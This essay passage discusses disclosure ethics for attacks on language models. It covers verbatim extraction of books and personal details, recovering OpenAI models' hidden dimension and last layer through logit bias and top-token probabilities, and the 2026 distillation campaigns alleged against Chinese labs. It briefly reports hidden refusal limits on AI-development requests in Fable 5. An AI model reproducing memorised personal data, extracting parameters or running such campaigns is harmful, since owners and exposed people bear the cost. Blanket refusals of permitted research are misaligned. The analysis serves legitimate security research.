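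The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, found that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Digital Policy Alert dates his opinion to November, evidently by mistake; Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller, said it was due on 3 September 2026. The finding concerns articles fetched from the web rather than recited from memory, so it doesn't directly answer the question in GEMA's case. The EU still has no final ruling on memorised text.

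### When the company told first is also the defendant

A researcher who reports an extraction only to the provider, and waits three months before publishing, gives the provider advance notice of evidence against itself. Suppose a novelist is suing a provider, and in September a researcher discovers that the provider's model can recite her book. The researcher reports this privately and waits until December to publish. In October the provider adds a filter that prevents further copying, but when the novelist's own expert tries the method in December, the model refuses. The text is still in the model, but she may now need a court order to prove it. If she settled the case in November, she did so without knowing that the model could recite her book.

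Ahmed and colleagues found their results about two months after the judgments in Bartz and Kadrey, so their embargo can't have affected either case. But if the timing had been slightly different, judges could have ruled that the writers who sued had no evidence of extraction while researchers were keeping that evidence from them.

An embargo on the finding also protects hardly anyone from attackers. As Cooper and colleagues put it, "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book" than extracting it from a model. Few pirates would pay $120 to extract an imperfect copy of Harry Potter, so the harm *h* from each new attacker in the earlier formula is close to zero. The provider may lose a great deal in court, but that would be for copying that had already happened, and an embargo isn't meant to give it time to prepare a legal defence.

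The provider should still get a chance to correct mistakes, and a week or two seems enough. For example, a chatbot might have found the text through web search instead of recalling it, which the provider could check quickly. The researcher could notify the author or publisher on the same day as the provider, and tell them the name of the book, the model, the date and the amount of text recovered.

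Publishing an extraction technique needs more caution than publishing the finding that a model memorised a text, because a method that extracts novels may also extract phone numbers. The technique should stay private while the provider works to block it, even if the researcher has already announced that the model can recite a book. Ahmed and colleagues' method was less risky to publish because it combined a jailbreak that was already public with repeated requests to continue, and the user had to supply the beginning of the target text.

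Researchers should record the exact version of the model, its settings, every prompt and the complete answers, and leave a copy with someone independent, such as a university, so that the evidence survives if the provider fixes the model. This matters less with open-weight models, because an author's expert can still test a downloaded copy of Llama years later. Researchers also shouldn't sign an agreement that lets the provider decide whether an author finds out that the model memorised their text.

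Researchers can have interests of their own. Several of those who attacked ChatGPT in 2023 worked for Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, and Cooper worked for Microsoft until December 2025. One safeguard is to publish results for every book tested, including those the model hadn't memorised. The figures for *Sandman Slim* are useful to Meta, and leaving them out would help Meta's opponents.

### People who don't know that a model memorised their details

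Suppose a woman removes her home address from a sports club's website because a former partner is harassing her. An AI provider has already copied the page, and its model has memorised the address. She has never used the provider's chatbot and doesn't know that it can reveal where she lives. If a researcher prints the address in a paper as proof that the attack works, the former partner can find it there without attacking the model.

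The woman's address was already public, as was every personal detail that Nasr and colleagues verified, since they checked each one against public web text. But that text only recorded what was online when it was collected. She could delete her address from the club's website, but not from the model or a published paper. Researchers should therefore never publish recovered personal details, even those they found elsewhere online.

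Blacking out the name isn't always enough, because a job title and a small town may identify someone. Digital fingerprints, which Weidener and colleagues used to withhold dangerous requests, don't protect phone numbers either, because a computer could fingerprint all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match. The safest approach is to publish a different sample. In their blog post, the researchers who attacked ChatGPT printed an investment firm's legal disclaimer and some computer code, which prove memorisation as well as a phone number would. Ahmed and colleagues released detailed comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, whose US copyrights have expired.

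The provider needs some of the real text to find and block it, and should get it through a secure channel. The researcher should delete her copy of the personal details once nobody needs them to verify the work. A record of the prompts, dates and totals is usually enough to keep. The advice for books is different because keeping complete answers preserves an author's evidence.

It would be kind to warn the woman as well, but tracking down thousands of people to warn them would intrude on their privacy further. A data-protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law, is often better placed to act. It can ask the provider questions that a researcher can't, and it has no commercial reason to play down the answer. Reporting to an authority makes most sense when the text includes medical details or many private addresses, or when the provider ignores the researcher. It would be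 excessive for a few office fax numbers. The initial report can describe the kinds of data and how often they appeared without including anyone's details.

### Publishing the rate before the method

Researchers can publish the rate of memorisation much earlier than the memorised text or the extraction technique. A researcher could announce that 17 percent of the outputs in her test contained personal details, that the provider knows, and that she will publish the method in 90 days. The announcement doesn't reveal anyone's address, but delaying it briefly is still reasonable if the provider can block the method within days.

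Publication also reaches people who can still protect others. The woman can't remove her address from a finished model, but a hospital that plans to train a model on patients' letters can still decide not to. Nasr and colleagues intended their paper as such a warning, and advised against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without "extreme safeguards". In the formula, the people who can act on the news are mostly those responsible for the next model's training data, and delaying publication gives them more time to make the same mistake.

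The rate at which a model copies its training data is only useful if readers know how the researcher measured it. For the same version of ChatGPT, copied passages made up 0.02 percent of the output with ordinary methods and over 5 percent with the strongest form of the attack. A provider and a critic could therefore truthfully cite very different rates for the same model.

Providers could publish better figures on memorisation than any outsider. They have the training data, so they can test directly whether a model continues it word for word, and they can do so before the chatbot training that hides memorisation. If OpenAI had published such a figure for the model underlying ChatGPT, its customers would have known about the memorisation before anyone attacked the model.

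## Model extraction, where the developer is the main victim

Someone who copies a model takes an advantage that the provider paid for, and the provider is also best placed to stop the copying. Its customers usually lose little, so someone who finds a flaw can report it privately without leaving many other people in danger. But private reporting only makes sense if there is a flaw to fix. There is one when an attacker can work out a model's parameters, because that depends on details of the service that the provider can change. There may be none when an attacker trains a copy on the model's answers, because that requires only the access every customer has.

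### How scores give away the last layer

To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. Most of the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and the last layer turns that list into the scores. The length of the list, called the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Meta's original Llama models had hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

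A tiny hypothetical model has a vocabulary of four words and a hidden dimension of two. If the hidden state is (a, b), the last layer gives "yes" a score of a, "no" a score of b, "maybe" a + b and "never" 2a − b. An outsider asks three questions and sees only the scores.

| Question | Hidden state (secret) | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
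| 3 | (4, 7) | 4 | 7 | 11 | 1 |

The scores for question 3 equal those for question 1 plus twice those for question 2. This happens because any pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so the scores for every later question will also be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two. Four scores could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the outsider can infer that the hidden dimension is two.

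In matrix form, Q = WH, where Q holds the scores, with a row for each token and a column for each question, W is the last layer, and H holds the hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, can't exceed the hidden dimension, and it equals the hidden dimension once the questions are numerous and varied enough. Rounding errors make the exact rank hard to measure in real models, so researchers look for the point where further independent variation becomes negligible. For Pythia 1.4B, whose details are public, that point came almost exactly at the true hidden dimension of 2,048.

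The scores also reveal the last layer, W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, G. If the developer doubled every number in the last layer and halved every hidden state, the scores would stay the same, and more complicated changes can cancel out in the same way. An outsider can't detect these changes from the scores, and so recovers WG rather than W. In the example, the scores for the first two questions are W multiplied by the two secret hidden states, which make up G.

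### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

Commercial providers don't normally show customers the score of every token. But in early 2024, OpenAI's interface for programmers showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The second feature, called logit bias, has ordinary uses, such as stopping a chatbot from using a particular word. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined the two features to reconstruct all the scores, a few tokens at a time.

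| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers published three of them because OpenAI had retired those models, and withheld the other two at its request. They didn't recover the last layer of the models marked as estimates, to keep the parameters secure.

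The researchers asked for permission first, and chose these models because they were the only commercial ones they had advance permission to attack. Permission was especially important because many of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, though one worked for OpenAI. Afterwards they deleted the data and told every provider they knew to be vulnerable about the attack. They also told several that weren't vulnerable, in case a variant worked on them. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive before the paper came out.

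Stealing the last layer did little damage in itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. They wanted to show that it was possible to steal exact information from a commercial model.

Coordinated disclosure works better for parameter recovery than for jailbreaks, prompt injection or training-data extraction. The slow vendor in the earlier example could wait because its customers bore most of the losses. In parameter recovery, the provider bears the losses itself, so it will act quickly without a deadline. It can also change its interface for all users at once, and hardly anyone else is exposed during an embargo. This may be why company policies accept reports of model extraction more readily than reports of other attacks.

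The embargo should still end, because companies that later build similar services need to know which combinations of options are unsafe. Carlini and colleagues also argued that attackers would probably find such a simple method themselves, and another team had just done so.

### Bug or feature

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently applied the same mathematics to a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000. From nearly 6,000 answers, the team measured a hidden dimension of at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that it was really 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty answers would push the measurement up. OpenAI had asked the other team not to publish the dimensions of two closely related versions, so the request protected less than OpenAI might have hoped.

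Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature. The set of all possible mixtures works as a signature of the model, so customers can use it to check which model they are paying for. Suppose a bank tests a model and then builds its help desk on it. If the provider later changes only its hidden instructions, the scores will change but will still be mixtures of the old ones. If the provider retrains the whole model, the new scores will not be mixtures of the old ones, and the bank can repeat its tests even if the provider never announced the change. The signature can also expose a company that sells somebody else's open-weight model as its own.

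Closing the leak removes some of these benefits. According to Carlini and colleagues, forbidding customers to use both options together would make their attack about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but would also hurt customers who use it legitimately. Another defence disguises the hidden dimension by adding fake numbers to the last layer, which would mislead honest auditors as well as thieves. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of the leak outweighed the harm to providers, since knowing the hidden dimension alone doesn't help a competitor improve its own model.

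They are probably right about the hidden dimension, though their paper also makes it cheaper to collect complete scores, which can help with copying. A provider could announce every change to a model, which would give customers most of the benefit without exposing any parameters. But customers would have to trust the announcements, whereas they could check a signature themselves.

Detailed outputs can also expose people other than the developer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores of just the 20 most likely tokens were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the question hadn't asked about. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered the hidden reasoning of several models from real sessions that people had posted online, and found access keys in that reasoning. A finder who recovers such material needs to consider the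 users too, because they can replace an exposed key only if somebody warns them.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation can work from a model's answers alone, without scores. The student who copied a paid spam filter needed only its verdicts, and a company can train a chatbot on another chatbot's answers in the same way. The copy won't have the same parameters, but it may be able to do many of the same things.

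In a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying in the letter that Chinese companies had moved beyond copying a model's reasoning to more elaborate training methods, and used intermediaries to get around access restrictions.

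Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

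In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses. It claimed that operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic published larger figures in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected. The periods differ, so the last column gives the approximate daily average.

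| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

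Google has also published warnings about distillation, but described the harm more narrowly. It said such attacks are mainly a breach of intellectual property and don't affect ordinary users or directly compromise confidentiality, according to Mediafax's *Companii americane acuză firme chineze că au copiat modele AI*, a Romanian report based on Euronews.

The US government sided with the American developers. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

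DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied publicly to the February accusation when TechInformed reported on it. China's embassy in Washington called an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and its commerce ministry called the later US claims "groundless and legally unsound". China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

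### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic said in February that it had identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods, the timing of requests and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. This sounds like good evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the records. If Anthropic gave the dates of MiniMax's alleged campaign, an outsider could compare them with MiniMax's public product plans, but couldn't count the exchanges.

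The counts also depend on how Anthropic sorted the traffic. Anthropic says the intermediaries mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a programmer in Shanghai who uses such a service to fix his website could look like part of a campaign.

Even a correct count doesn't show how much the copying helped. EconoTimes notes that the published figures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That suggests the exchanges could have been very valuable, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek or Alibaba got the same improvement. The model signature that Finlayson and colleagues described can't show this either, because a copy trained on Claude's answers has its own last layer.

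The advisory is some additional evidence, since intelligence agencies may have sources that Anthropic doesn't. But the White House promised in April to share intelligence about distillation with American AI companies, and Anthropic gives technical evidence to the authorities. If each side relies partly on what the other told it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Who gains from publication

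Other providers gain most, because they can look for the same accounts and intermediaries in their own records. They don't need a public report for that, because a provider can send them the details privately within hours, as Anthropic says it does, without telling the distillers how it detected them.

Some ordinary people can also protect themselves if they learn of these attacks, despite Google's view that they aren't affected. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the intermediaries use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, and often save their customers' conversations and sell them without consent. Some AI labs also secretly sent their users' requests to Claude to collect the answers. A company that hears about this can check its bill for requests it never made and replace its keys. Someone who uses a cheap intermediary can stop giving it private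 documents. A warning would help these people most if it named the services involved.

Competitors and developers of open-weight models gain if a report explains how to collect useful answers without getting caught. Anthropic says one lab tried over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then scaled up the few that worked. A public list of successful techniques would have made this testing unnecessary. A list of the signs that Anthropic uses to detect a campaign would be almost as useful, because distillers could avoid producing them.

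How much the public loses when competitors learn these methods depends on how safe the copies are. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. This is plausible, since a company that wants Claude's coding skill has little reason to copy its refusals. But developers who copy a model can add their own safeguards.

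Copies can also be much cheaper. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, complained in the April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Customers may welcome the lower cost. If a small business switches from a $10 service to a $3 copy that works equally well, it gains $7 of the $10 that the original provider loses, so the earlier formula shouldn't count all of the provider's lost sales as harm. The public could still lose in the long run if developers invest less in new models because competitors will copy them.

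### Why there is no patch for distillation

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for distillation because the copier uses the product for its normal purpose. In Anthropic's example, any customer might ask the model to analyse data like an expert, and the request becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. No single request is a flaw that someone could report, and researchers who delayed publication would have no fix to wait for.

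A provider can ban accounts used for extraction, but Anthropic says new ones replace them, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Martindale points out that purchased conversations are even harder to stop. If a lab buys conversations that real customers had for their own purposes, the provider sees only real customers.

Providers can make their answers less useful for training. Anthropic said in October that, by its own early measurements, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If a 90 percent cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99 percent cut would leave about 1.5 million.

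Some of this protection inconveniences honest customers. Anthropic warned developers that they might need to adjust programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it and save space. The company also said its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, which could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests a month for a business that sends a million.

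Secret countermeasures are worse, because customers can't tell why they got a poor answer. In June, Anthropic apologised for Fable 5's hidden limits on requests about AI development and made them visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop these refusals. A provider can keep its detection methods secret and still tell users when it has limited an answer.

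The surest defence is to keep a model away from the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are available only to selected organisations. But a company that restricted all its models this way would do little business.

### When the victim publishes the attack

With most attacks, an outsider finds the flaw and the company would rather keep it quiet. With distillation, the provider finds the attack in its own records, suffers the loss, chooses the defence and decides what to tell the public. It has no vendor to negotiate with, and the company it accuses is usually a competitor.

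Anthropic has several interests in the story. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has long supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. It sent the letter about Alibaba ahead of a Senate hearing on AI and, according to Lawfare, wrote in it that the campaign turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

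Anthropic's accusations could help or hurt its planned sale of shares to the public. The claim that Chinese competitors owe their progress to copying may reassure investors, but it may also make them wonder what Anthropic's lead is worth if competitors can copy its models so cheaply. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how defensible that lead is.

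Critics also accuse American AI companies of hypocrisy, since many trained their models on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February accusation with the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison is a fair comment on Anthropic's moral position, but it doesn't affect whether the fraudulent accounts existed. A novelist whose book Anthropic copied could reasonably object both to that copying and to the extraction of Anthropic's models.

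A provider in this position should warn the owners of stolen keys immediately and send technical details to other providers privately. It can't give the accused company much notice while a campaign is running, because the company could switch accounts and destroy evidence. Once the provider has banned the accounts, though, it loses little by sending its main evidence to the accused company and waiting a week for a reply. The public report should include the reply, the dates of the campaign and the rule used to count exchanges, but leave out the signs that identify distillers.

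An independent auditor could check the rest. For example, a university could examine a random sample of 1,000 of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba and estimate how many look like training material and how many came from ordinary customers of an intermediary. The auditor would have to keep the conversations confidential, because some may contain the private documents of people who did not know they were talking to Claude.
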